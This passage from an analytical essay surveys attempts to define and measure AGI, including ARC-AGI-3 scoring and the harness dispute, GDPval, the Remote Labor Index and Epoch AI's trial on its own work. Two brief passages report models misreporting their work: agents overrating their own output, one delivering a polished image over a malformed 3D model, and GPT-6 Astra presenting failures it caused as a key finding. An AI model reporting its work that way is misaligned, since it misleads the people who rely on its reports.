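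Defenders of the definition have a good answer to the point about bundled abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues test each ability separately, rather than inferring memory from mathematics, because a machine may have one without the other. They also say that their score does not directly predict automation. On this view, a model that fails a puzzle because it cannot see it properly still lacks something that an educated adult has. This argument supports the profile of scores better than it supports the claim that each domain score measures the ability it is named after.

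Another advantage is that psychologists drew up the theory's list of abilities before anyone was arguing over AGI, so a company cannot quietly drop the domains in which its system does badly. Aguilera Briones rates the definition highly on this point, but notes that adapting the tests and choosing the weights came later, and that the definition does not specify whether performing when prompted is enough.

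There is also no obvious rule about tools. Hendrycks and colleagues treat internet search as a way of covering up poor recall, but they let GPT-5 decide how long to reason before answering, which might also count as covering up a weakness. Krakauer compares testing a tool-using model without its tools to forbidding a literate person to write anything down. An evaluator who counts a model's notes and search tools as part of the system will give it a higher memory score than one who does not, and neither human psychology nor the scores show which evaluator is right.

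### Google DeepMind's plan

The framework that Burnell and colleagues published in March 2026 also starts with human psychology, but draws more widely on cognitive science and neuroscience. It lists ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. Burnell and colleagues do not count speed as a faculty, because it depends partly on hardware, but they recommend measuring it throughout.

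The plan has three steps:

1. Give the system many tasks for each faculty, in varied formats. The tasks stay private, and an independent party checks them and the results.
2. Give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school.
3. For each faculty, report what percentage of those people the system outperforms.

This approach meets several objections to Hendrycks and colleagues' score. It measures people instead of assuming how they would perform, and it reports a profile, so strength in one faculty cannot hide weakness in another. Testing people takes time, but *Psychometrically derived 60-question benchmarks* suggests it could be practical. The paper uses results from 591 models to cut three large benchmarks to about 60 questions each, roughly the length of a long human intelligence test.

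Burnell and colleagues prefer to test the whole system, including its built-in tools, and to give people the same tools. They admit that this makes some results hard to interpret, since a system that searches the internet for a historical date demonstrates its ability to search rather than its memory.

They say that a system above the human median in all ten faculties would be likely to perform well in many real situations. Most people don't meet this standard themselves. If scores on the ten faculties followed bell curves and each pair correlated at 0.5, roughly as human test scores do, only about one person in 11 would be above the median in all ten. A system could therefore fall short of the standard and still have a better profile than most people in the sample.

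No one has yet measured a machine with the framework, and the profiles that Burnell and colleagues publish are for hypothetical systems. They found gaps in existing benchmarks, and Google launched a contest on Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions, to build tests that would help fill them. Even with those tests, researchers would have to establish how a machine's score for a faculty relates to its performance in practice. Burnell and colleagues expect a system that plans badly to struggle with long tasks, for example, but say this still needs evidence.

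## Can the ability to learn new tasks be measured?

A profile of abilities records what a system can do when it is tested. François Chollet argued in 2019 that such a record cannot measure intelligence. With enough training data, or enough of their own knowledge written into the program, developers can make a system good at almost any single task without making it better at handling new ones. Chollet therefore proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills.

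### Chollet's definition

For a single task, and leaving out the weights, Chollet's formula comes down to a ratio:

efficiency = generalization difficulty / (priors + experience)

- Priors are what the system knew before it met the task, including anything its programmers built in.
- Experience is the information it takes in while learning the task.
- Generalization difficulty is how far the situations in the test differ from the ones it practiced on.

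A system's intelligence is a weighted average of this ratio over a chosen range of tasks, counting only learning that reaches a set level of skill. Suppose two programs start with the same knowledge and learn a card game equally well, but one needs 50 practice hands and the other needs 50 million. The first program is more intelligent on this definition, although both would get the same score on a benchmark of card-playing skill.

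Chollet defines all three quantities by the length of computer programs, as Legg and Hutter do with K, so nobody can calculate them exactly. He also has to choose a range of tasks, and he chose the kind people can do. A practical test can then hold priors roughly equal by relying only on knowledge that nearly everyone has from early childhood, such as the idea that objects persist and can block one another.

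Chollet co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that builds such tests and runs contests on them. It defines AGI as a system that can learn every skill people can learn, as efficiently as they do. As a working criterion, ARC Prize (2025) said that AGI will have arrived when nobody can find tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI.

### The two earlier tests

Chollet published the test now called ARC-AGI-1 with his 2019 paper. The test-taker sees a few pairs of colored grids, each showing a pattern before and after a change, and must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Every task has its own rule, so remembering old answers should not help. Two people who tried the private tasks scored 97% and 98%, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

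The winner of a 2020 contest scored only about 20%, using a program that searched huge numbers of possible rules. Language models also did badly for years, even as companies made them much larger. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's technical report on its third test, dates the improvement to OpenAI's o1 and o3, models that reason at length before answering. Models that answer without reasoning still did badly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026, so the test had detected a real difference between two kinds of system.

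ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025 with rules that take several steps to work out. People needed about 300 seconds per task, compared with 30 for the original. That spring, o3 scored 3% and the average person scored 60%, according to *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*. ARC Prize (2025) reported that the best commercial model had reached 37.6% by December. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 reached 95.8%, according to ARC Prize's *Results*.

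The foundation doubts that all of this progress reflects better learning. A program can easily check the answer to a grid puzzle, so a model can invent puzzles, solve them, keep the correct solutions and train on them, perhaps millions of times. The *ARC-AGI-3* report concludes that something like this happened, whether or not companies intended it. Its evidence is that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the test's numbering of colors in its reasoning, although the prompt neither named the test nor explained the numbers. If the foundation is right, developers had again used training data to produce skill, on a test Chollet designed to prevent this.

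Small, specialized systems can also score well. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that a model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the ARC-AGI-2 public leaderboard. That is about 12 times o3's score, though on a different set of tasks, and few people would call so small a model generally intelligent.

### 135 games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaces the grid puzzles with 135 small computer games. The foundation published 25 of them, keeps 55 "semi-private" ones for testing commercial models and reserves the other 55 for its contest. The screen is a grid of 64 by 64 squares in up to 16 colors. On each turn the player presses one of a few keys, undoes a move or clicks a square. Nothing on the screen changes between turns, so quick reflexes don't help.

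Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. The player has to explore, work out how the game behaves and what counts as winning, and then plan the moves. Each game has several levels, the first of which serves as a tutorial, and later ones combine what the player has learned.

The designers tried to make the games new and impossible to win by luck. They left out letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go". They considered two games probably too similar if one program could solve both and still be at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions. They aimed to reject any level that random play would win more than once in 10,000 tries, though they allowed lucky wins on the tutorial levels.

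The private games are harder than the public ones and deliberately different from them, which makes it harder for a developer to prepare a model for them. But because the games are private, outsiders cannot repeat the official test. *Schema* (2026), a study of software for playing the games, had to use the 25 public games and their 183 levels, and the foundation says scores on those are not a valid measure of progress toward AGI.

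### How the score works

The score for each level compares the number of actions the AI took with the number a person needed:

level score = (human actions / AI actions)²

If the human figure is 10 actions and the AI takes 100, the ratio is 0.1 and its square is 0.01, so the AI gets 1% for that level. Without the squaring it would get 10%. The foundation squares the ratio to heavily penalize trying moves at random until something works.

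| AI's actions, where a person needs 10 | Ratio | Level score |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.25 | 100% under the March rule, 115% now |
| 10 | 1 | 100% |
| 20 | 0.5 | 25% |
| 50 | 0.2 | 4% |
| 100 | 0.1 | 1% |

The last row is hypothetical, because official runs stop once the AI has used five times the human number of actions. An AI that needed 100 actions would be cut off at 50 and score nothing, and the lowest possible score for a completed level is 4%.

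At launch, the foundation capped the score for each level at 100%. In April 2026 it raised the cap to 115%, so that one slow level would not spoil the score of an otherwise excellent game. A game's score is a weighted average of its level scores, with later levels counting more. In a five-level game, level five counts five times as much as level one, and an AI that matches the human figure on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores 6/15, or 40%. A game's score cannot exceed 100%, and the total score is the average over all games.

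The formula covers only part of Chollet's definition. It counts the experience a system gains inside the game, but not what the system learned beforehand or how much computing it does between moves. As *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out, a model can reason for any length of time without penalty. Because earlier learning is not counted, the test depends on the games being so unfamiliar that earlier training does not help, and the history of ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 gives some reason to worry that it might. OpenAI's training data are private, so outsiders cannot check whether its models were trained on similar games.

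### Which person is the standard?

Accounts of ARC-AGI-3 differ on how the human baseline is set because the definition changed. At launch, the baseline was the second-best result among about ten people playing the game for the first time. In April 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation changed it to the median player's result on each level, after finding a level where an early, uninformed choice could rule out the shortest solution. A lucky player could therefore set a standard that skilled players could not reach. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that this change and the new cap together raised scores by only about half a percentage point.

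The median covers only the players who completed the level, so it is a stricter standard than a median of all players would be. The foundation says that people can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two people finished each one. Its records for the 25 public games, the easier set, list 342 attempts, and 145 of them (42%) reached the end. All ten people who tried one game finished it, but only two of twelve finished another. OpenAI estimated from the same logs that the average tester would score 48%.

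momom2, in *momom2's Shortform*, a forum post about the test, calls the launch comparison of 100% for people with under 1% for AI "basically p-hacking", meaning that the designers chose the analysis to get the result they wanted. The criticism of the comparison is fair, because one number is the share of games that somebody solved and the other is a single player's efficiency. But the models would have been far behind in March even if the foundation had compared them with a human average of 48%. The misleading comparison matters more now that models score near 100%, since that result is well above what an average person would get.

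### From under 1% to 100%

When the foundation launched the test, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the best official score, at 0.5%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.4%, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 0.2% and xAI's Grok 4.20 0.1%. Less than six months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. A harness is the software around a model during a test, which controls what the model sees, remembers and can use.

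| 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The 81.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 comes from Faisal's report of the results the foundation released on December 4. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz gave 79% in November, but the foundation's own figure is more reliable. ARC Prize lists the model's 97.7% without naming a harness. It also lists the Provider Adapter scores for GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, so the 97.7% is probably a Provider Adapter score too.

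The standard harness carries forward only the notes a model writes. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories, using features built by the model's developer. Comparing scores across the two harnesses is misleading. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* corrects the outlet's earlier coverage, which had compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% without saying that the harnesses differed.

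### The dispute over harnesses

In March the foundation refused to use any special software for official scores. It told each model little more than that it was playing a game and should try to win. It argued that a future AGI would not need outside help with new tasks, and that scores achieved with software built for these games would partly reflect the intelligence of the people who built it.

The foundation supported this by hiring researchers to build harnesses around three public games and then testing the harnesses on the rest. With a harness from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. The foundation concluded that such improvements do not carry over to unfamiliar games. But neither game was among the three that the researchers had worked with, so this example shows that the improvements carry over to some unfamiliar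 games and not others.

OpenAI objected in July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). After every move, the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning, so the model had to work out the game again from only its past moves and short notes. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. A single screen has 4,096 squares, so the history could hold at most about 42 screens, while a person takes about 50 moves to finish one level of a public game. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized old messages instead of deleting them, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text.

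The foundation replied that it avoided company-specific settings to keep comparisons fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. By September it had decided to report both kinds of score. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the standard harness compares models through the same minimal interface, while the Provider Adapter measures how well a model does with the memory features its developer designed for it.

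The Provider Adapter better matches the conditions in which people took the test, because human players remembered their reasoning between moves and did not have to rely on notes. The adapter also adds no knowledge of the games. But it makes companies harder to compare, because a better score may come from a better model or from better memory software. The choice of harness also changes the ranking. Claude Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points on the standard harness but trails it by about two on the Provider Adapter.

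GPT-6 Astra's results at different settings show how much memory matters. On the Provider Adapter, it scored at least 96.7% even with its reasoning switched off, 34 points above its best result on the standard harness. On the standard harness, it scored higher with no reasoning (35.2%) than with a little (17.5%), possibly because a model with its private reasoning switched off writes more of its thinking in its visible notes, which that harness keeps.

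There is also disagreement about whether the test's format lowers models' scores. People see each game as a picture, while a model usually receives the screen as text, with a number for each color. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* concludes that perception, not planning, governs scores on the test. The foundation designed the games to test reasoning, and it considers the Duke result proof that the format does not hold models back. That result shows that a model can solve a game in this format, but models might solve more games if they could see them as people do. If so, a low score partly measures vision, as it did when language models took Raven's Progressive Matrices. A score of 100% avoids this problem because a model that wins every game has overcome any difficulty the format causes.

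A harness can also give a model advantages that the human players did not have. Given a place to run code, GPT-6 Astra wrote software for each game, including a maze solver and a program that predicted how guards would move. The human players could not run code and had no scratch pad. The foundation therefore treats such results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

### Why a perfect score is not proof of AGI

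On the Provider Adapter, GPT-6 Astra took fewer actions than the human standard on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize accepts that the model has passed human level by the foundation's own measure of efficiency, but does not call it AGI, although some people in the industry did that month. The foundation had said at launch that saturating the test would not be "proof of achieving AGI". Its reasons are that the test has a narrow scope and format, that the same moves always get the same response from the games, and that the games have fixed goals, unlike much of the real world.

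This follows from the foundation's definition, which requires a system to learn *any* skill that a person can. A system that fails at the games does not meet the definition, but one that succeeds has shown only that it can learn this kind of game. The foundation made the first inference in April, when it published its records of human play with the comment "We do not yet have AGI. This dataset is the receipt." The inference was valid then, but no similar test could prove that AGI had arrived.

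The model is also efficient only in its use of experience, not money. The 99.9% run cost $18,817 for the 55 games in the semi-private test, or about $342 per game. The foundation paid its human testers about $13 per game, plus $5 for each one they finished. Chollet's definition concerns only experience, so the cost does not count against the model there, but an employer who asked whether the system learns as efficiently as a person would care about both.

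One point in the tests' favor is that they have produced results that surprised their own designers. Before the launch, the foundation expected action efficiency to go on separating people from AI, because it thought a model might finish a game but would need far more exploration. It was wrong about the best models, which play about as efficiently as people once they understand a game. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues complain that no result could refute most claims about machine intelligence, but the foundation made a claim that a result could refute and then reported the result. Researchers can also inspect how a model fails. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes the foundation's study of 160 recorded games by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which traced scores below 1% to three recurring mistakes.

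No ARC test measures AGI as the foundation defines it, since each test covers one kind of task and the definition covers all kinds. A skeptic can also argue that none of the tests can have measured AGI because the foundation replaces each one as soon as AI passes it. The foundation itself calls the gap between AI and people "definitionally a moving target", and The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* attributes the progress on ARC-AGI-1 to developers' optimization for the test. But the tests can still measure something narrower. ARC-AGI-3 measures how many moves a system needs to master a small, unfamiliar game with fixed rules, and its results were clear in both March and September, though they differed.

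The working criterion for AGI is harder to defend than the individual tests. Under this criterion, AGI arrives when nobody can find a task that is easy for people and hard for AI. Designers can prove that such a task exists by producing one, but if they fail, they may only have run out of ideas or money. The foundation does not specify how long they must search before concluding that no such task remains.

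The next test may also stop comparing models with ordinary people. Faisal reports that the foundation plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027 and focus it on the "invention gap", meaning tasks that require new ideas and not just known ones. The earlier tests allowed a comparison with ordinary people because members of the public could do every task without training, but many people would struggle to invent something new in a 90-minute session. If the foundation can find inventions that ordinary players manage easily, ARC-AGI-4 will extend the same measurement to another ability. If it has to use exceptional people as the standard, a model could fail the test and still learn as well as most people.

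## Can AGI be measured by the human work a system can do?

OpenAI's charter defines AGI in terms of work, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Mastering unfamiliar games does not show that a system can do such work. Defining AGI by work has a practical advantage over definitions based on learning or mental abilities, because people who disagree about what intelligence is may still agree on whether a set of accounts is correct. But applying the charter's definition would require deciding how to interpret almost every word of it.

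### What the charter leaves open

The charter's phrase "highly autonomous" limits how much help the system may have, so a system that needs close supervision isn't AGI, however good its work is. If a lawyer corrects a contract that a chatbot drafted, the finished contract does not show that the chatbot outperforms lawyers. But lawyers also get help from colleagues, templates, search engines and their clients' answers to questions. An evaluator has to decide which of these the machine may have and how often a person may step in. Morris and colleagues instead keep autonomy out of their definition and grade it separately, from AI as a tool to AI as an independent agent, because people may choose to supervise a system that could work alone.

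"Systems" could mean one program that does every job or a large collection of specialized ones. "Outperform" could refer to quality, speed or cost. A translation program that is slightly worse than a professional translator but nearly free might take over the market. "Humans" could mean average adults or people trained for the job.

Whether a system can do "most" human work can depend on whether physical work counts. Dingel and Neiman (2020), in *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?*, estimated that people could do 37% of American jobs entirely from home, and that those jobs paid 46% of all wages. If physical work counts, doing all of those jobs would still not amount to most work, by number of jobs or by wages.

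### Hours and wages can give opposite answers

An evaluator also has to decide how to count "most". Here is an invented economy with three occupations:

| Occupation | Hours worked | Hourly wage | Total wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home care aide | 600 | $15 | $9,000 |
| Bookkeeper | 250 | $30 | $7,500 |
| Lawyer | 150 | $90 | $13,500 |
| Total | 1,000 | | $30,000 |

Suppose that a program outperforms the bookkeepers and the lawyers but cannot care for anyone. It covers 400 of the 1,000 hours (40%) and $21,000 of the $30,000 in wages (70%), so it is AGI if we count wages but not if we count hours. A robot that outperformed only the aides would cover 60% of the hours and 30% of the wages, so it would be AGI if we count hours but not if we count wages.

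Counting by wages can also make a program lose its status as AGI by lowering the wages for the work it does. If the program is cheap and widely available, people will pay less for that work. Suppose that bookkeeping falls to $10 an hour and legal work to $20, while the hours stay the same. The program's share is now $5,500 out of $14,500, or 38%, so it no longer counts as AGI, although it can do the same work as before. To avoid this, an evaluator would have to fix the list of jobs and their wages at some date before the system came into use.

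Wages are also a debatable measure of value, since an aide's low pay does not prove that care matters little. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, reject using shares of the economy to choose what to test. Their benchmark, GDPx, covers 11 fields where they expect the best models to matter most, such as chip design and cybersecurity, and omits government and real estate. This is a sensible way to track the most advanced models, but it would be a poor test of the charter's definition because it leaves out a lot of the ordinary work that "most" refers to.

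### Google DeepMind's levels

Morris and colleagues avoid the problem of economic value by counting cognitive tasks. Their scheme is a grid. One side separates narrow systems, which do a clearly defined task or set of tasks, from general ones, which do a wide range of non-physical tasks. The other side grades performance, mostly by percentiles of people who have the relevant skill:

| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example in 2023 |
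|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue | None |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes | None |

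General systems must also have metacognitive skills, such as learning new tasks and knowing when to ask a person for help. This requirement matters because no list of tasks will ever be complete, and a system that learns well and knows its limits can cope with work the list leaves out.

Morris and colleagues do not say which tasks belong on the list, what proportion of them a system must master, or whether any besides the metacognitive ones should be required. The answers affect more than borderline cases. Suppose "most" means more than half. A system that reaches the 95th percentile on 60% of tasks and the 10th percentile on the rest would count as Expert, while one that reaches the 60th percentile on every task would count only as Competent. Many employers would prefer the second system because it does no task very badly. The metacognitive requirement might disqualify the first, but only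 if its weak tasks included metacognitive ones.

Percentiles also require a lot of human data. With 1,000 tasks, 50 skilled adults per task and five hours per attempt, an evaluator would have to pay for 250,000 hours of work, or about 125 people working full time for a year. Fifty adults per task are enough to estimate the median, but far too few to estimate the 99th percentile.

### A contract that depended on AGI

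Microsoft and OpenAI had to apply a definition of AGI with money at stake. Microsoft's investment gave it rights to OpenAI's technology, but those rights originally did not extend to AGI, and OpenAI's board was to decide when it had been achieved. This gave OpenAI a reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft a reason to object.

The $100 billion threshold reported from their 2023 agreement was the maximum profit that OpenAI's earliest investors could receive. A number is easier to check than a phrase like "most economically valuable work", but this threshold was still open to dispute because OpenAI's systems only had to be capable of generating the profit. Until they generate it, any claim that they can is a forecast. That forecast also depends on the market, since a competitor selling an equally good model for less could keep OpenAI's from meeting the threshold.

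In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI. Their announcement did not say who would sit on the panel or what definition it would use. An outside panel reduces the conflict of interest, but it does not provide a test for AGI, and a panel with different members might decide differently on the same evidence.

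In April 2026 Microsoft and OpenAI removed AGI from their revenue-sharing terms, so as of December 2026 the payments no longer depend on whether it has arrived. Critics can fairly point out that two companies with billions of dollars at stake and excellent lawyers preferred to do without the concept. But this is weak evidence that no definition could work, because companies change contracts for many reasons, and fixed payments are easier to plan around than payments that depend on a scientific finding.

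### GDPval

OpenAI released its own test of paid work, GDPval, in September 2025. The test covers 44 mostly digital occupations, the ones with the highest total wages in each of nine large sectors of the American economy. This corresponds to counting by wages in the invented example.

One Useful Thing's *Real AI Agents and Real Work* describes a test in which experts with an average of 14 years of experience designed realistic tasks that would take a professional four to seven hours on average. Other experts and the AI systems then did the tasks, and a third group of experts compared the results without knowing which came from AI. The usual score is the share of comparisons in which the graders rated the AI's work at least as good as the expert's.

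When GDPval launched, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, scored 47.6%. In April 2026 OpenAI reported 84.9% for GPT-5.5. Ties count as successes, so a system exactly as good as the experts would score somewhat above 50%, but well below 84.9%. OpenAI has since built GDPval v2, which has longer projects in consulting, finance and design. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points above its predecessor on that test, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). GDPval v2 is internal to OpenAI, so outsiders cannot repeat the measurement.

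Another test of paid work gives a very different impression from the GDPval result, which alone might suggest that AI already outperforms people at most digital work.

### The Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (2025), from the research nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, introduced a benchmark of the same name. Dan Hendrycks, a co-author, also led the work on the ten-domain definition of AGI, which excludes economic know-how. The index measures that know-how directly. According to Epoch AI's results page, also titled *Remote Labor Index*, the benchmark consists of 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, including architecture, video animation, game development and data analysis. The projects total more than 6,000 hours of professional work worth over $140,000, an average of about 25 hours and $580 each.

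An AI agent receives the client's brief and files and has to deliver the finished product. Human judges compare it with the work of the professional who did the original job. The automation rate is the share of projects in which they consider the AI's version at least as good. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives the most recent results, from July 2026:

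| System | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| Best agent at launch, 2025 | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |

GPT-5.5 scored 84.9% on GDPval and 6.3% on the Remote Labor Index, though both test economically valuable work. The index's projects take several times as long as GDPval's tasks, and many require a 3D model or an animation, while most GDPval tasks require a document, a spreadsheet or slides. The choice of tasks therefore largely determines whether AI seems to have nearly overtaken professionals or barely begun to catch up with them.

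The rise from 2.5% to 15.8% in less than a year is too large to be chance. But with 240 projects, the margin of error for Fable 5 is about five points either way, even if the projects are a fair sample of freelance work. The rise reflects more help as well as better models. For the newest three models, the testers allowed up to 24 hours per project, provided more than 30 professional applications, and added a second AI agent that criticized the work until it approved it or the money ran out. The budget was $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5, because its tokens cost more. The testers say they want to measure what a model can realistically do, which is reasonable, but the scores from 2025 and 2026 describe systems with different amounts of help.

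The critic was useful because the agents tended to overrate their own output, a failure of the metacognition that Morris and colleagues require. One project called for a realistic picture of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive image from an image generator, but the 3D model that the picture should have shown was crude and malformed.

The Center for AI Safety also tried replacing the human judges with an AI. It calibrated the automatic judge on four older systems, which people had given a combined rate of 3.3%, and then ran it on two newer ones. The judge gave GPT-5.5 17.9% and Opus 4.8 18.8%, more than twice the human figures, but it still ranked the models in nearly the right order. A developer could use such a judge to see whether a new model is better than the last one, but a claim that AI outperforms people depends on the absolute rate, which was wrong. To notice the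 fake bathroom, a judge has to open the 3D file and inspect it, and AI agents are still weak at using 3D software.

### Epoch AI's test on its own work

In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI tested six models on 11 tasks drawn from its regular work, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Graders used the criteria that the group applies to its employees. According to *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), a model's score on a task is the share of those criteria it meets, and only 100% would mean that the group could safely hand over the task.

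Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports the group's November tests of newer models, in which Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra stayed at 65%. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached contractor level when analyzing a data center.

We should expect an average of 82% with no task passed when a job has many requirements. If a task has 20 requirements and a system has an 82% chance of meeting each one independently, it will meet all 20 only about 2% of the time. Even at 95% per requirement, it would meet all 20 only 36% of the time. This calculation is simplified, since some requirements are easier than others. Hong and colleagues suspect that the models earned many of their points on the easy ones.

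The models often failed because of poor judgment. In October, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their output limit so low that 22% of runs could not return an answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Fable 5.1 produced a chart too cluttered to read easily, even though it had many examples of the group's graphic style. The models did better at tasks with clear instructions, such as coding and data analysis.

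No model passed any task, but the group had removed a simple chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first try. The group now partly automates that step. If a test drops the tasks AI can do, AI will always fail the ones that remain. The staff standard and the hand grading are still strengths, but all 11 tasks come from one small research organization, so they are weak evidence of how well AI can do nursing, accounting or sales.

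### Do economic benchmarks measure something of their own?

These tests are useful evidence for the charter's definition only if they measure something that exams in science and mathematics don't. In August 2026, *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) examined this with data from a public leaderboard run by Artificial Analysis. Four of the leaderboard's 12 benchmarks with wide enough coverage represent paid work: a test of command-line tasks, two tests of conversational agents, and GDPval. Zhu fixed the hypotheses and thresholds before analyzing the data. The main analyses used the 96 model configurations that had scores on all 12 benchmarks, counting one model at two reasoning settings as two configurations.

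Zhu tested the benchmarks' structure with a factor analysis, which found one dominant general factor. In a version with three factors, it accounted for 74.5% of the variation that the benchmarks share, and about half of the variation in models' general scores was associated with their release dates. Zhu then removed the effect of release date from every score and found that the four economic benchmarks did not form a factor of their own. A further factor would have needed a strength of at least 1.57 to exceed what random data would produce, and the strongest candidate reached 0.91.

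The predictive test left out one economic benchmark at a time and predicted models' scores on it from their scores on the other 11. The average of the other scores predicted 77% of the variation, and three factors predicted 81%. That improvement is small but hard to explain by chance, so on this test the benchmarks measure more than one ability.

Zhu presents this as a disagreement between two standard tests of validity, and recommends that benchmark builders run both. The tests do disagree, but less than this suggests, because the structural test is much harder to pass with only 96 configurations. The improvement also disappears with another family of prediction methods, which fit the data less well. Three factors helped just as much with the eight academic benchmarks, so the extra information they carry isn't specific to paid work. Zhu notes that a better test would leave out all four economic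 benchmarks at once or compare the scores with something outside the leaderboard.

The result is awkward for the charter's definition, because a leaderboard column labeled "economic" repeats most of what the other columns show, so a high score there adds little evidence that a system can do jobs. But general scores can miss differences that matter at work. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on Epoch AI's overall index of benchmark scores, but Hong found them 17 points apart on the group's own tasks.

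### Jobs and tasks

All of these tests score tasks or projects rather than whole jobs. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and a similar benchmark called APEX-Agents. They expect progress on these benchmarks to come with real usefulness. But because the tasks are well defined and mostly self-contained, they conclude that even high scores would not show that AI could take over a digital profession from end to end. Professionals spend much of their day finding out what the task is. GPT-5 did worse when OpenAI shortened the GDPval instructions and left more for the model to work out.

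The charter's wording leaves open whether "work" means tasks or jobs, and the two readings can give very different results. Suppose a system outperforms people at 80% of the tasks in every occupation but fails at least one task in each. It does 80% of all work if "work" means tasks, and none if it means jobs. One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* avoids the ambiguity by defining AGI as a system that matches most experts at most of the mental work people do at a computer. The post acknowledges that this leaves out most jobs, in which using a computer is one task among many.

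Defenders of task-based tests can reply that employers do not need a machine that can do a whole job. They can give it the tasks it does well and leave the rest to people, as Epoch AI does with its simple charts. This is a good defense of the tests' economic relevance. But a system that depends on people to split up the work and catch its mistakes is not "highly autonomous", as the charter requires.

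*Improving AGI Evaluation* (Hawkins, 2025) proposes varying how much direction a system gets in a test. In one proposed test, the system processes documents according to a job manual in which a few rules conflict. With the most help, it is told in advance which rules may conflict, and that it may ask for more information or refer a case to a manager. With the least help, it is told only to process the documents in its inbox according to the manual. Passing with the least help would be much better evidence of autonomy, and the difference between the two scores would show how much the system relies on a person who already knows where the problems are.

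The most direct test would be to give a system a job. The AI researcher Nils Nilsson proposed something like this in 2005 as the "employment test", in which machines would have to do the jobs that people do for pay. A trial in one job would take months, and showing that a system can do most work would require trials in a fair sample of jobs, with similar tools and supervision in each. AI companies now release new models so often that they would probably have replaced the tested system before the study ended.

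## Did any test settle the 2026 claims that AGI had arrived?

Several people declared in 2026 that AGI had arrived, without waiting for a machine to hold a job for months. Four academics argued early in the year that existing language models already qualified. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, announced AGI in March and again in September. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, said he thought the company had reached AGI when it released GPT-6 Astra on September 3. We can test the critics' argument on these claims.

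### The academics' argument

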